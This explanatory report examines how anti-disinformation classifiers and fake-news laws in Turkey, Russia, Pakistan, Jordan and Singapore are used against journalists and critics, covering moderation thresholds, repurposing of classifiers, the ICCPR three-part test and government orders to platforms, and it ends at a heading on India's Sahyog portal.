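# How anti-disinformation laws and classifiers are turned to political censorship, and what limits it

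## What is an anti-disinformation classifier, and when does its use become censorship?

An anti-disinformation classifier is a machine-learning model that labels or scores content, such as a post or a video, by how likely it is to be false or misleading. Social media companies use these models because users post far more than any staff could review. Governments have mostly used laws to punish false statements or order companies to remove them, though some also run their own detection systems.

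Both approaches have legitimate uses, because an invented cure can kill people and a forged notice with the wrong polling date can make them miss the vote. But they can also silence a reporter whose story is true or contains an ordinary mistake. To see how these uses differ, suppose a reporter in a provincial town posts that the district hospital has run out of oxygen and that the health ministry knew.

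### False statements and the laws against them

If the reporter made the story up to damage the ministry, the post is disinformation, which is false information spread with intent to deceive. If a nurse misread a delivery sheet and the reporter believed her, it is misinformation, which is false but not meant to deceive. Khan (2021), in *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression*, pointed out that people who mean no harm share falsehoods that others planted, so the same sentence can change category as it spreads. Irene Khan, who wrote as the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council, found no agreed definition of disinformation. The European Commission's definition covers false content made to deceive or for profit, while Khan's requires an intention to cause serious social harm.

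A fake-news law punishes statements that the authorities hold to be false, or orders their correction or removal. It can therefore be used against a reporter whose post is true if a ministry denies it. Singapore's 2019 statute, for instance, lets any minister declare a statement false, and a court considers the question only afterwards. The Center for International Media Assistance (CIMA) counted 105 laws against false or misleading information in 78 countries between 2011 and 2022, 36 of them from 2020. Most target content, but some only promote media literacy or require platforms to publish more about themselves, so the number of actual fake-news laws is smaller. Penalties include fines, prison, compulsory corrections and licensing rules.

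Authorities can treat an honest mistake as a lie even where the statute distinguishes them. Turkey's Article 217/A covers false information spread "solely with the intention of creating anxiety, fear or panic". In April 2026, a Turkish court jailed a local editor pending trial although he had corrected the error in his report, as the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) reported in *Journalist Mehmet Yetim arrested in Turkey for ‘spreading disinformation’* (2026).

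### The path of one post

The operator, meaning whoever runs the classifier and decides what happens to flagged content, first chooses what to scan. A platform already holds the reporter's post, whereas an outside body has to copy public posts or wait for complaints. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, checks content against its rules when someone posts it. For most types of violation, its systems find more than 90% of the content it acts on before anyone reports it, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, last updated in 2023.

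The classifier then scores the post against a content policy, the written rules that say which content counts as a violation. A health rule might say, "Remove false claims that a hospital cannot treat patients." People at the company write the policy, and usually people also label thousands of example posts according to it to train the model. (Some newer models, called policy-conditioned classifiers, take the policy as an input and need no retraining when it changes.) In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, published in March 2026, Meta wrote that its staff would continue to write the policies and train and evaluate the models even as AI systems took over more of the enforcement. If the oxygen post scores 0.83, that number reflects how strongly it resembles the posts labellers marked as violations, and nobody has checked with the hospital whether the post is true.

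A score has no effect until someone attaches an action to it. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that makes the prediction and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a reviewer. The system acts when the score is above a set threshold. If the operator removes posts automatically at 0.95 and sends anything above 0.70 to a person, the oxygen post goes to a reviewer. If the operator lowers the removal threshold to 0.80, the system removes the same post before a reviewer reads it, even though the model and the score are unchanged.

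Precision and recall measure how well a given threshold works. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts break the rule, and the classifier flags 80 posts, 60 of which are violations. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the target class, here 60 out of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of the target class that the classifier flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Raising the threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide because it is 99.4% in this example and would still be 99% for a model that never flagged anything.

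*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined what the eight largest social media platforms in the EU reported for the second half of 2025 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Facebook reported a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.99 for user content but a recall of 0.0015, which would mean that its systems caught fewer than two in every thousand violations. That is so low that it may reflect how the company counted. Facebook also reported about 184 million actions taken on its own initiative under its own rules in those six months, so even a precision of 0.96, if it held for all of them, would mean more than seven million mistakes. The platforms made these measurements themselves, against their own policies, and the figures don't measure whether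 a policy is legitimate, since a classifier trained to find criticism of a minister could also have a precision of 0.96.

Whether a person looks at the post depends on the operator. Meta's reviewers start with content that could do severe harm, is spreading fast, or very probably breaks the rules, and their decisions are used to train the next version of the model. Many posts never reach a reviewer. TikTok fully automated 91% of the moderation decisions it reported to the EU.

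Meta summarizes its options for handling a post as "remove, reduce and inform", which means taking the post down, showing it to fewer people (demotion), or attaching a label with more information. The company's policy staff decide which treatment each violation gets, and users can appeal. When the law requires it, people at Meta also refer cases to the police. Police officers, prosecutors and judges then decide what happens, and Meta's content policy does not bind them.

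### Three ways to repurpose a classifier

Repurposing means using a system built for one stated target against another. An operator gives a classifier for false health claims a *new target* by using it to flag complaints about the health ministry. This requires a change to the labelled examples, the written policy or the list of known items to match, but the change may be small. The oxygen post both makes a claim about health and criticises officials, so a looser reading of the health rule could be enough for a classifier to begin catching posts like it.

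A *new operator* can turn a classifier to censorship without changing the model. A company might hand its classifier to a ministry, or a ministry might download a model that anyone can run. The scores stay the same, but the person who sets the threshold and reads the flagged posts now has different interests and perhaps the power to arrest people.

A *new consequence* can be attached to a label without changing the classifier's target or operator. For example, prosecutors might use as evidence a label that once only told readers "this claim is disputed". This change is easy to overlook because an engineer who inspected the model would find nothing different. But an operator who set the threshold to allow four mistakes in every hundred labels did so on the judgement that a mistaken label does little damage and can be corrected on appeal, and nobody has judged that the same error rate is acceptable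 for arrests.

The three often occur together, but they leave different evidence and need different remedies. A ban on retraining, for example, does not stop anyone from attaching a new consequence to a classifier's existing output. Not every abuse involves a repurposed classifier. If a state commissions a model to find insults to its president, the model is a censorship tool from the start, and a prosecutor who files charges after reading a newspaper has not used a classifier.

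### The three-part test

A restriction on speech, including moderation, is censorship if it fails any part of the test in Article 19(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, not merely if somebody dislikes the result. This is the most widely accepted test, and the treaty binds most of the world's states. The standard reading of the article is *General comment No. 34* (2011), by the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty. A state may restrict expression only under a law that is precise enough for people to know what they may say and that doesn't give officials unfettered discretion. The restriction must protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. It must also be necessary and proportionate, which means the least intrusive measure that would work. The state must show a direct and immediate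 connection between the particular statement and the threat.

In the case of the oxygen post, public health is a listed aim, and a false report might send patients away from a hospital that could treat them. A government would have an arguable case for publishing the hospital's stock figures and requiring a link to them under a clear law, but almost no case for jailing the reporter. Khan considers criminal penalties disproportionate in all but the most egregious cases, and the committee holds that punishing a journalist solely for criticising the government can never be necessary. Some bans on falsehood are still permissible. Khan's example is an election law against false statements about the integrity of the vote, provided that it is narrow and limited in time and leaves political debate alone.

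The test is easy to apply to images of child sexual abuse, because a statute can define them by what the picture shows. The aim is to protect the child in the picture, and every copy does harm, regardless of who posts it or what the caption says. Once a reviewer has confirmed an image, software can find copies through hash matching, which compares short digital fingerprints of files against a list.

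"False" is harder at each of these points. Legislators struggle to define it. Under the Singapore statute, which Khan quotes, "a statement is false if it is false or misleading". Suppressing falsehood is not in itself a legitimate aim, so the state has to name some other harm and prove that the statement is linked to it. That harm depends on who believes the statement and what they then do. The Covenant also allows no general ban on erroneous opinions. Technology that detects copies is less helpful too, as Meta illustrates with three nearly identical images. The first has a misleading health headline, the second is a screenshot of the first with a menu bar added, and the third has two words changed so that the headline is accurate. A system that matches loosely enough to catch the screenshot risks removing the accurate version.

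ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, goes further and argues that letting public officials decide what counts as truth gives those in power a right to silence any opposition. Taken literally, that is too strong, since courts rule on truth in fraud and defamation cases. But those cases involve an identifiable victim, a specific loss and a judge, and the objection does apply to the many fake-news laws that require none of these.

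The treaty binds states, not companies. If the ministry demands that a platform remove the oxygen post, the state has restricted speech and must justify doing so, but if the platform removes the post under its own health rule, no state has restricted anything, even though the decision may be a bad one. The user sees the same notice in both cases. Khan's predecessor as rapporteur urged companies to hold themselves to the same standard as states, but this is only a recommendation.

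### What outsiders can know about automation

Many of the best-known cases of anti-disinformation measures used against journalists are prosecutions in which no classifier is known to have been used. A joint statement by the International Press Institute and other press freedom groups (IPI, 2026) counted at least 83 journalists charged under Turkey's disinformation law since October 2022. Where the origin of such a case is public, it is often a complaint from someone with a grievance. Prosecutors began investigating the news site bianet after a ruling-party member of parliament complained that the site had named him or her in an article (bianet, 2026). The reporter İsmail Arı went back to jail in October 2026 after a complaint by a former head of the broadcasting regulator, according to bianet's *Journalist İsmail Arı formally arrested on ‘disinformation’ charges* (2026). After an earlier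 arrest, Arı said in a message relayed by CPJ (2026) that the authorities were using his posts and videos as evidence, but this does not imply that software found them. CIMA describes arrest as an "alternative nontechnical route" for governments that cannot remove content themselves, so a long list of prosecutions may even be a sign of weak technical control.

It is also a mistake to assume that a decision involved no automation because nobody mentioned any. Platforms in the EU must file a statement of reasons for each restriction in a public database, but the database omits the content itself for privacy reasons. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that this leaves a category label as the main clue to which rule a platform enforced. The entries on automation are unreliable too. Trujillo and colleagues found that X marked nearly all its decisions as non-automated, although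 it made them almost instantly. They also found that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their periodic reports but classed none of their database entries as fully automated.

Researchers can sometimes use timing to infer whether a label was applied automatically. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) treats labels that appear at scale within seconds of a post as probably automatic, while labels that take hours or days suggest that people applied them. This inference is sensible, but it doesn't show who chose the target. Showing that a classifier was used for censorship requires evidence of which system scored the content, who ran it, and whether its output reached the person who ordered the removal or arrest, and few public cases include all of this evidence.

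## How have fake-news laws been used against journalists and opposition politicians?

Prosecutors don't need a classifier to treat a news report as disinformation, only a copy of the post and a judge willing to jail its author. In prosecutions in Turkey, Russia, Pakistan and Jordan, officials applied the label "false", and no classifier is known to have done it for them.

### Turkey's Article 217/A

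Article 217/A of the Turkish Penal Code punishes spreading false information with one to three years in prison. The Constitutional Court holds that there is an offence only if the information is false and concerns the country's internal or external security, public order or public health, and the speaker spreads it publicly, in a way liable to disturb the public peace, with the sole intent of creating anxiety, fear or panic. A separate provision increases the sentence by up to half for offences committed through the media, so a reporter can face up to four and a half years.

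Turkey's parliament passed the article in October 2022 with assurances that prosecutors would not use it against journalists, according to Bianet's *Disinformation law used against 83 journalists since 2022*. Bekir Bozdağ, then justice minister, said it was for acts aimed "not at the individual but at disrupting social peace", according to *Censorship Law Cases* (2026) by the Media and Law Studies Association (MLSA), which defends journalists in Turkish courts and observes their trials. His examples were Gezi (the mass protests of 2013), Kobani (the deadly protests of 2014 over the siege of a Kurdish town in Syria) and Hendek (the fighting in Kurdish cities in 2015 and 2016). He was already tying the offence to political unrest rather than to something like a fake cure. As late as February 2026, Feti Yıldız, a senior lawmaker who helped bring about the law, said it "has no issue with news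 or journalists".

Days before the vote, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, had urged Turkey not to enact the article. It found that terms such as "misleading information" and "disrupting public peace" could be read in very different ways, and that nobody had shown a pressing need to add a new offence to existing law. Opposition members of parliament then asked the Constitutional Court to annul the article. In November 2023 a majority refused, holding that the elements of the offence were clear. The court's president, Zühtü Arslan, dissented and warned of a "monopoly on truth". The dissenting judges worried that the safeguards depended on an expectation that the law would be interpreted in good faith, rather than on its text.

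### How often Turkish prosecutors use it

The figure of 83 journalists comes from the data-journalism outlet Veriler Ne Diyor, which by 8 April 2026 had found them accused under the article a total of 114 times. A joint statement by press freedom groups, ECPMF's *Turkey* (2026), describes them as "charged 114 times", which is too strong. The 114 is the sum of 54 investigations, 39 court cases, 11 detentions and 10 arrests, and prosecutors dropped 41 of the 54 investigations, according to the breakdown in Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s disinformation law used to charge at least 83 journalists since 2022*. (The Stockholm Center is a monitoring group founded by exiled Turkish journalists. Much of its reporting relays Turkish newspapers.)

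Later figures suggest that arrests have become more frequent. CPJ documented 16 arrests and detentions of 14 journalists between the start of 2026 and 4 September, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey uses disinformation law to silence journalists, CPJ says* (2026). Veriler Ne Diyor had counted 21 in the three and a half years to April. The periods overlap and the two groups may count differently, but method alone is unlikely to explain a monthly rate about four times as high. CPJ's figure also predates a weekend in October when the authorities jailed or put under house arrest four more journalists, according to CPJ's *Turkey* (2026).

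But journalists are a small share of the people investigated. MLSA reports investigations of 4,590 people in the law's first two years, and 93 investigations of journalists by February 2025, which is about 2%. MLSA's other figure, that over 72% of cases target journalists, comes from 39 hearings attended by its own observers, who mostly follow press trials. The other defendants include lawyers, a doctor and two executives of the country's main business association, who each received a deferred sentence of more than 15 months. Nasuh Mahruki, a former head of a search-and-rescue association, spent two weeks in jail in late 2024 after objecting to the electoral board head's comments on electronic voting. The authorities also used the article against opposition politicians before the May 2023 elections.

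### How prosecutors show falsity and intent

A court jailed the local editor Mehmet Yetim over a report he had corrected. On 17 April 2026, he posted that a parent had attacked a teacher with a knife and injured a deputy principal at a school in Şanlıurfa province. There had been an intruder with a knife, but nobody was hurt. Yetim deleted the post and shared the governor's statement, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey arrests journalist over post on school knife attack despite later correction*. Police raided his home at dawn the next day. His lawyer told CPJ that he was arrested because screenshots of the original post were still circulating.

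The indictment of Fatih Ergin, news coordinator of the daily *Nefes*, shows in more detail how prosecutors try to establish the elements of the offence. On 27 September 2026 Ergin reported the death of Turgay Tamer, a doctor. Police had earlier questioned Tamer in a reopened inquiry into a former intelligence officer's death in prison. Ergin wrote that Tamer had worked in forensic medicine, but Tamer had actually been a doctor at the prison campus where the officer was held. Ergin corrected the error about 90 minutes later, and a court jailed him the following day.

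To show that the post was false, prosecutors obtained a letter from the district health directorate confirming that Tamer had never worked in forensic medicine. To show that it threatened public peace, they argued that a journalist's post could reach a large audience and undermine confidence in the inquiry, and they cited another user who had shared it with the comment "The executions have begun". These details come from Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Jailed Turkish journalist faces up to 4.5 years* (2026). None of this evidence bears on whether Ergin's sole aim was to spread panic, and his quick correction suggests that it was not. The mistake hardly changed the story, since a doctor from the officer's own prison is at least as relevant to his death as a forensic specialist. Ergin says that many outlets published the same information but only he was jailed.

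On 23 September 2026, Ali Tarakçı posted, "A very important minister will resign on Friday," and no minister did. *Freedom of Expression and the Press in Turkey*, Expression Interrupted's weekly bulletin on press trials, reports that his indictment cited some 5.2 million views and a negative effect on the foreign exchange market. The market effect is the most concrete harm alleged in these cases, because a false rumour about a minister can move a currency. But a forecast is neither true nor false when someone makes it, so a prosecutor would have to show that Tarakçı had no source or did not believe the source he had, and the number of views is not evidence of either.

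In other cases the authorities' own documents supported the journalist. Gülnur Saydam of the daily *Cumhuriyet* reported that a district of Istanbul had sold land that residents used as a road. Prosecutors opened an investigation even though the ruling-party-run municipality had confirmed the sale in writing (Stockholm Center for Freedom, *Turkish journalist faces disinformation investigation over land sale confirmed by municipality*, 2026). Another journalist stood trial for describing unrest in a prison after the February 2023 earthquakes, and during the trial official correspondence confirmed the report. At least 14 journalists faced accusations over earthquake coverage in the year after the disaster, several for writing about how the state distributed aid.

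### Who complains

Some of the best-documented cases under Article 217/A, which is meant to protect the public from panic, began when officials complained about coverage of themselves. İsmail Arı, who investigates corruption for the daily *BirGün*, is the journalist most often accused under the article. By early 2026 prosecutors had dropped four investigations of him, and a fifth case had ended in acquittal. In March a court jailed him over reporting on public money for foundations linked to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's family. Arı said the information had long been public.

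Ebubekir Şahin filed the complaint that led to the October arrest. Arı had reported allegations that Şahin gave relatives management posts at the broadcasting regulator while he headed it, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish court jails journalist after complaint by former broadcasting regulator chief* (2026). The charge, however, concerned a repost. Şahin had posted about attending an event with a man whose name later came up in a financial investigation, and Arı reposted this next to a newspaper report. The indictment said this distorted "the apparent truth" and faulted Arı for not checking the reliability of his source, who was Şahin himself.

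At the trial on 19 November 2026, Şahin's lawyer argued that the posts created a misleading perception of a public official. One of Arı's lawyers, Kerem Altıparmak, replied that the indictment treated one man's grievance as if it affected the whole country. The prosecutor then asked for an acquittal because perception alone could not constitute the offence, and the court agreed, according to Taşkıran's (2026) report from the hearing, *Court rules for acquittal and release of İsmail Arı*. The Constitutional Court's majority had said the article would work this way, with every element read strictly. However, the judge who ordered Arı's detention a month earlier did so with the same post to read.

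Eight days later another court tried Mustafa Balcı and Şaban Sevinç after a complaint by Ömer Çelik, the ruling party's spokesperson. Sevinç told the court that he had shared a statement by Balcı about a photograph, and that the footage it came from was already public. The court acquitted Balcı of all charges and sentenced Sevinç to one year and three months for spreading misleading information, according to Haberler's *Mahkeme Balcı'nın beraatine, Sevinç'in 1 yıl 3 ay hapisle tahliyesine karar verdi* (2026). If Sevinç described the post accurately, he was convicted for repeating a claim that Balcı was acquitted of making. The court may have had a reason to treat them differently, such as something Sevinç added, but a journalist would struggle to predict that result from the statute.

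That same week, the head of the state's Religious Affairs directorate filed a complaint against a *BirGün* reporter who had covered his trips abroad, Expression Interrupted reported. Some of these stories may contain errors, and officials are entitled to complain about false ones. But defamation law already gives them a remedy, and it doesn't require anyone to exaggerate the risk of public panic.

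### Jail before the verdict

Most of the prison time that Turkish journalists have served under the article came before any court had ruled on the charge.

| Journalist | Subject of the statement | Time in jail before trial | Result by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinan Aygül | Alleged abuse of a child by a police officer and a sergeant | 8 days, December 2022 | 10-month sentence, overturned; acquitted in 2024 |
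| İsmail Arı | Public funding of foundations | 75 days, March to June 2026 | Freed; proceedings continued |
| Mehmet Yetim | Injuries in a school attack | About 5 weeks, April and May 2026 | Freed |
| Ali Tarakçı | A minister's resignation | 46 days, September to November 2026 | Freed pending trial |
| İsmail Arı | Repost of an official's own post | 30 days, October and November 2026 | Acquitted |
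| Mustafa Balcı | Allegation involving the ruling party's spokesperson | 48 days, October and November 2026 | Acquitted |
| Şaban Sevinç | The same allegation | 48 days, October and November 2026 | 1 year 3 months; freed after the hearing |

A conviction often brings no further time in prison. In every conviction that MLSA monitored, the court deferred the sentence, so the conviction stays off the defendant's record unless they commit another offence within five years. Arı said after the October arrest that he was going to jail on a charge that would not put him in prison even if he were convicted. For such a defendant, pretrial detention is the heaviest penalty available, and a judge can impose it without deciding whether the statement was false. A released defendant can also be detained again. A court freed Yetim after about a month, but the prosecutor appealed and another judge ordered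 his rearrest, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish court orders rearrest of journalist a day after release* (2026). He was finally released on 22 May.

Some of the jail time listed alongside these charges resulted from other charges. MLSA's case table lists 201 days of detention for the reporter Furkan Karabay, but according to its text, the detention arose from a separate case, as did most of the serious charges against him, including insulting the president. Alican Uludağ of Deutsche Welle, whom press freedom groups often name alongside Arı, was also jailed for insulting the president. Counting such detentions under Article 217/A overstates its importance among the several laws that Turkish prosecutors use against the press.

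MLSA concludes that the trial process is the punishment and deters reporting even when it ends in acquittal. This is plausible, but MLSA's observers recorded what happened in courtrooms and did not measure the effect on reporting. The claim that journalists escape conviction is also out of date. MLSA states in its summary that every concluded journalist's case ended in acquittal, but its own table includes a deferred ten-month sentence for Yüsra Batıhan, who had accused the disaster agency of obstructing the press and seizing aid after the earthquake. Sedef Kabaş received ten months in November 2025 for a post attributing a forecast of steep energy price rises to the central bank governor. On one day in April 2026, courts sentenced Murat Ağırel and Barış Pehlivan to 15 months each for comments on Turkey's trade with Israel, and Zafer Arapkirli to two and a half years in connection with a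 post condemning attacks on Alawites in Syria. Ağırel and Pehlivan could still appeal.

### Russia's Article 207.3

Russia's parliament added Article 207.3 to the Criminal Code on 4 March 2022, eight days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, making it a crime to publicly spread "knowingly false information" about the use of the armed forces. The maximum prison term for the basic offence was three years at first and has been five since 2023. The sentence is five to ten years if the speaker used an official position, acted in a group or acted out of hatred, and up to 15 years if the statement had grave consequences. Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of the lower house, said on the day of the vote that people who had lied about the armed forces and discredited them would face very tough punishment.

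Alexei Gorinov, an opposition member of a Moscow district council, was the first person to go to prison under the article. At a council meeting in March 2022 about a children's drawing competition, he objected that children were dying in Ukraine and called the invasion a war. In July a court sentenced him to seven years, which an appeal court cut by one month. In 2024 a military court gave him three more years for "justifying terrorism" in conversations with other inmates. His council seat counted as an official position, which helped move the 2022 case into the higher sentencing range. In Turkey, prosecutors cited Ergin's profession to show that his post was dangerous. Both approaches expose people whose work is public debate to heavier punishment than a private citizen would face for the same words.

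A Russian court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years in prison in December 2022 for a YouTube broadcast about the killing of civilians in Bucha, near Kyiv. Russia expelled him in a prisoner exchange in August 2024, and he said he had not consented to go. The journalist Maria Ponomarenko received six years in February 2023 for a post about the bombing of the Mariupol theatre, where hundreds of civilians had taken shelter.

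The word "knowingly" should protect anyone who believes what they say, but Russian prosecutors avoided this limit by treating the Defence Ministry's statements as the standard of truth. On that approach, a statement that contradicts the ministry is false, and a speaker who was aware of the ministry's account must have known it was false. Extensive independent evidence existed for the events Yashin and Ponomarenko described, but it could not help them because the courts had already accepted the army's version. Turkish prosecutors could at least point to a real error in the cases of Yetim and Ergin. Russia's prison terms are also far longer, and defendants there serve them.

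### Pakistan and Jordan

In January 2025 Pakistan added section 26A to its cybercrime law, which set a prison term of up to three years for intentionally spreading information online that a person "knows or has reason to believe" is false and that is likely to cause fear, panic, disorder or unrest. The information minister, Attaullah Tarar, presented the amendment as a protection for working journalists. In March 2025 investigators arrested Farhan Mallick, the founder of the online channel Raftar, over videos they called anti-state. Days later they arrested the reporter Waheed Murad over social media posts, some of which repeated a Baloch politician's words. Courts granted both men bail.

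The "reason to believe" standard makes the offence easier to prove than the Turkish or Russian one. A prosecutor need only show that a reporter had grounds to doubt a story, not that the reporter knew it was false. A court could treat a ministry's denial as such grounds, so a journalist who asks the ministry for comment before publishing could end up creating evidence for the prosecution.

Jordan's cybercrime law of 2023 sets a minimum of three months in prison, a fine of 5,000 to 20,000 dinars (about $7,000 to $28,000), or both, for sending or resending false news that targets national security or community peace. The same article covers online defamation, and prosecutors can act without a complaint when the target is a state body or an official. Without a complaint, observers can't see which official wanted a case brought, as they often can in Turkey.

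In June 2024 a court in Amman sentenced the journalist Hiba Abu Taha to a year in prison under this law for an article about Jordanian companies and trade with Israel. The charges were inciting strife and targeting community peace, so prosecutors did not have to show that the article was false. Governments with several overlapping speech offences can choose whichever is easiest to prove, so repealing a false-news clause may change little if the others remain. Singapore relies mainly on correction orders rather than prison, and Malaysia repealed its fake-news law less than two years after passing it.

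### The worldwide count

The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) counts the journalists in jail on 1 December each year. It found nine held on false-news charges in 2016, 28 in 2018 and 39 in 2022. Those 39 were about one in nine of the 363 journalists in jail in 2022. Most of the others faced charges such as terrorism or crimes against the state.

A census of this kind suits countries such as Russia, where sentences run for years, but it is a poor measure of a law enforced through short detentions. Arı spent 105 days in jail during 2026 and was free before the end of November, so a count on 1 December would leave him out, along with Yetim, Tarakçı, Balcı and Sevinç. The figures therefore understate how many journalists are jailed under such laws in a year, and exclude everyone who faced an investigation or a travel ban without going to jail.

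### The case for such laws

Governments argue that false reports spread faster than corrections and can do damage before anyone checks them. In 2022, Erdoğan defended the campaign against disinformation by saying that "digital fascism" threatened people's access to accurate information. The concern about false reports was especially reasonable in the Yetim case. In the three days before the incident, a gunman had injured 16 people at a school in the same province and a 14-year-old had killed nine at a school in Kahramanmaraş. Parents who read that another attacker had injured a deputy principal could well have panicked, so the authorities had good reason to publish the facts quickly. They did, and Yetim himself shared the governor's statement. It is hard to see how jailing him afterwards made the public safer.

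Courts have punished people for inventing dangerous stories without relying on a broad ban on falsehood. Before the 2020 US election, the political operatives Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent out automated calls, many of them to Black neighbourhoods, claiming that police would use records of postal votes to find people with old warrants. Prosecutors in Ohio charged them under an ordinary telecommunications fraud law, and both men pleaded guilty. The claim was specific and deliberately false, and it was meant to keep people from voting. The case supports the Venice Commission's doubt that Turkey needed a new offence.

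Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to send, without reasonable excuse, a message that the sender knows to be false and intends to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to a likely audience. During the riots of August 2024, Dimitrie Stoica of Derby pretended in a TikTok livestream that rioters were chasing him. He pleaded guilty and received three months in prison. The maximum sentence is less than a year, and recognised news publishers cannot commit the offence. The knowledge requirement probably protects journalists more than that exemption does, since many of the Turkish cases concern posts on journalists' personal accounts. Stoica knew that nobody was chasing him, but no public evidence suggests that Yetim or Ergin knew of his mistake when he posted.

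## How do government orders reach platforms' moderation systems?

When a court jails a reporter, the report often stays online. The government usually needs the platform that hosts the report to remove it. Large platforms already have systems that scan uploads and can hide a post within seconds. A government can get a post removed without access to those systems by making it more expensive for the company to leave the post up than to remove it.

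### From a single order to an automatic filter

Suppose the health ministry wants the post about the hospital's oxygen removed. It sends the platform an order that gives the post's URL and cites a law. The platform doesn't need a classifier to comply, because an official has already picked the post and an employee can remove it by hand.

Turkish law allows four hours to carry out a block ordered on public-order grounds, and India cut its deadline for complying with orders from 36 hours to three in February 2026. In three hours a company can check that an order is genuine, but it can hardly check whether the targeted claim is true, for example that a provincial hospital has run out of oxygen.

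Governments can punish both a company and its local staff for refusing an order. Turkey can ban advertising on a platform that disobeys and slow its traffic by up to 90%. India requires large platforms to appoint local compliance officers, who face criminal liability if the company ignores an order. *Repression by Legal Means* (Mahapatra, Sombatpoonsiri and Ufen, 2024) argues that platforms would rather censor legitimate criticism than risk prosecution. Its evidence is a database of more than 200 cases against journalists, academics and activists in six Asian countries. The database doesn't record how companies reached their decisions, so the motive is a reasonable inference.

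Many companies compromise by withholding, which means hiding a post or account only from users in the country that issued the order. In May 2025 X withheld the account of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the jailed mayor of Istanbul and the opposition's presidential candidate. Users abroad could still read the account, which had 9.7 million followers, according to *Tagesschau cites EngelliWeb on the restriction of İmamoğlu’s X account* from İFÖD, Turkey's Freedom of Expression Association, whose EngelliWeb project tracks blocked sites and accounts. Withholding limits a government's reach to its own territory, but it doesn't help a local reporter whose readers all live there.

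Other users may then repost the oxygen story. The ministry could send an order for every copy, or the platform could add the post to a matching list and remove copies automatically. Under India's IT rules of 2021, large platforms must "endeavour" to use automated tools to find content identical to anything they have already removed on an official notice. One notice can therefore add a target to a matching system without retraining.

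The EU's highest court accepted a similar step in 2019, after the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek sued Facebook over a post that called her a "corrupt oaf". The court ruled that a national court may order a platform to remove identical posts, and also posts with an equivalent meaning if automated tools can find them without the company having to assess them itself. Under that ruling a court must first find the original post unlawful, whereas in India an official's notice is enough.

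A platform that expects more orders may also start removing posts that nobody has complained about. Suppose a classifier's score *s* is the true probability that a post breaks the rule. Leaving the post up has an expected loss of *s* × *L*, where *L* is the loss from missing a violation. Removing it has an expected loss of (1 − *s*) × *C*, where *C* is the loss from a mistaken removal. Removal has the lower expected loss when *s* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*).

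If *C* is 19 and *L* is 1, the threshold is 0.95, and the oxygen post, with its score of 0.83, stays up until a reviewer reads it. If a new law raises *L* to 5, the threshold falls to 19/24, or about 0.79, and the system removes the post automatically. Real scores are rarely exact probabilities, and companies don't publish these calculations. But the example shows how a fine can lead a platform to remove a post that no official has seen, leaving its author with no order to challenge in court.

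Freedom House, a US organisation that rates internet freedom in 70 countries, reported in *Freedom on the Net 2023* that laws in at least 21 of them required or encouraged platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured political, social or religious speech. The figure counts countries with such laws in the year to May 2023, and doesn't measure how many platforms complied or how many posts they removed. "Encouraged" is also a broad word. Freedom House's later annual reports have had other themes, so the figure is still widely cited, though it predates changes such as India's three-hour limit.

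### Singapore's correction orders

Under Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), a minister can act against a false statement of fact if the minister considers this to be in the public interest. The minister instructs an office within the media regulator to issue the order. The order is usually a correction direction, which leaves the post up but makes its author add a notice that it is false and a link to the government's version of the facts. The minister can also order the author to take the post down.

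If the author refuses or is out of reach, the minister can order the platform to act. A targeted correction direction requires the company to show the government's notice to users in Singapore who saw the post, and a disabling direction requires it to hide the post from all users in Singapore. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to S$1 million, plus up to S$100,000 for each further day it fails to comply.

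An author who objects can go to the High Court only after the minister has refused a request to cancel the order. The order normally stays in force in the meantime. The court can set it aside if the statement is true, if it is an opinion and not a statement of fact, if the author never communicated it in Singapore, or if compliance is technically impossible. These grounds do not include an error in the minister's judgement of the public interest. Appeals occasionally succeed. In 2021 the Court of Appeal set aside part of an order against the opposition Singapore Democratic Party.

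The first four orders, in November and December 2019, all went to critics of the government: a member of one opposition party, the leader of another, the Singapore Democratic Party, and the *States Times Review*, a website whose editor, Alex Tan, lived in Australia. S. Iswaran, then communications minister, told parliament that this was a "convergence or coincidence". Four cases are too few to prove a pattern, and opposition politicians make more disputed claims about the government than its supporters do. But ministers can declare criticism of their own policies false, so the law does little to rule out deliberate targeting of critics.

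Not every order has concerned domestic politics. In May 2021 the health ministry had Facebook and Twitter show users in Singapore a notice that there was no "Singapore variant" of the coronavirus, after Arvind Kejriwal, then chief minister of Delhi, warned Indians about one.

The government first ordered Tan to post a correction. When he refused, it ordered Facebook to attach one. Facebook added a label saying that it was legally required to tell users that the government said the post contained false information. In February 2020 the government ordered Facebook to block the whole page in Singapore, and Facebook complied under protest. Officials named the page each time, and there is no sign that a classifier was involved.

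Ministers defend the law by saying that a correction lets readers compare both versions, that the law covers facts and not opinions, and that the courts make the final decision. Letting readers compare versions is an advantage over deletion. The government also publishes its reasons with each order, so anyone can judge whether its reply answers the claim. But the comparison argument doesn't apply to disabling directions, because people in Singapore can't open the blocked page to compare it with the government's version.

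### India's Sahyog portal

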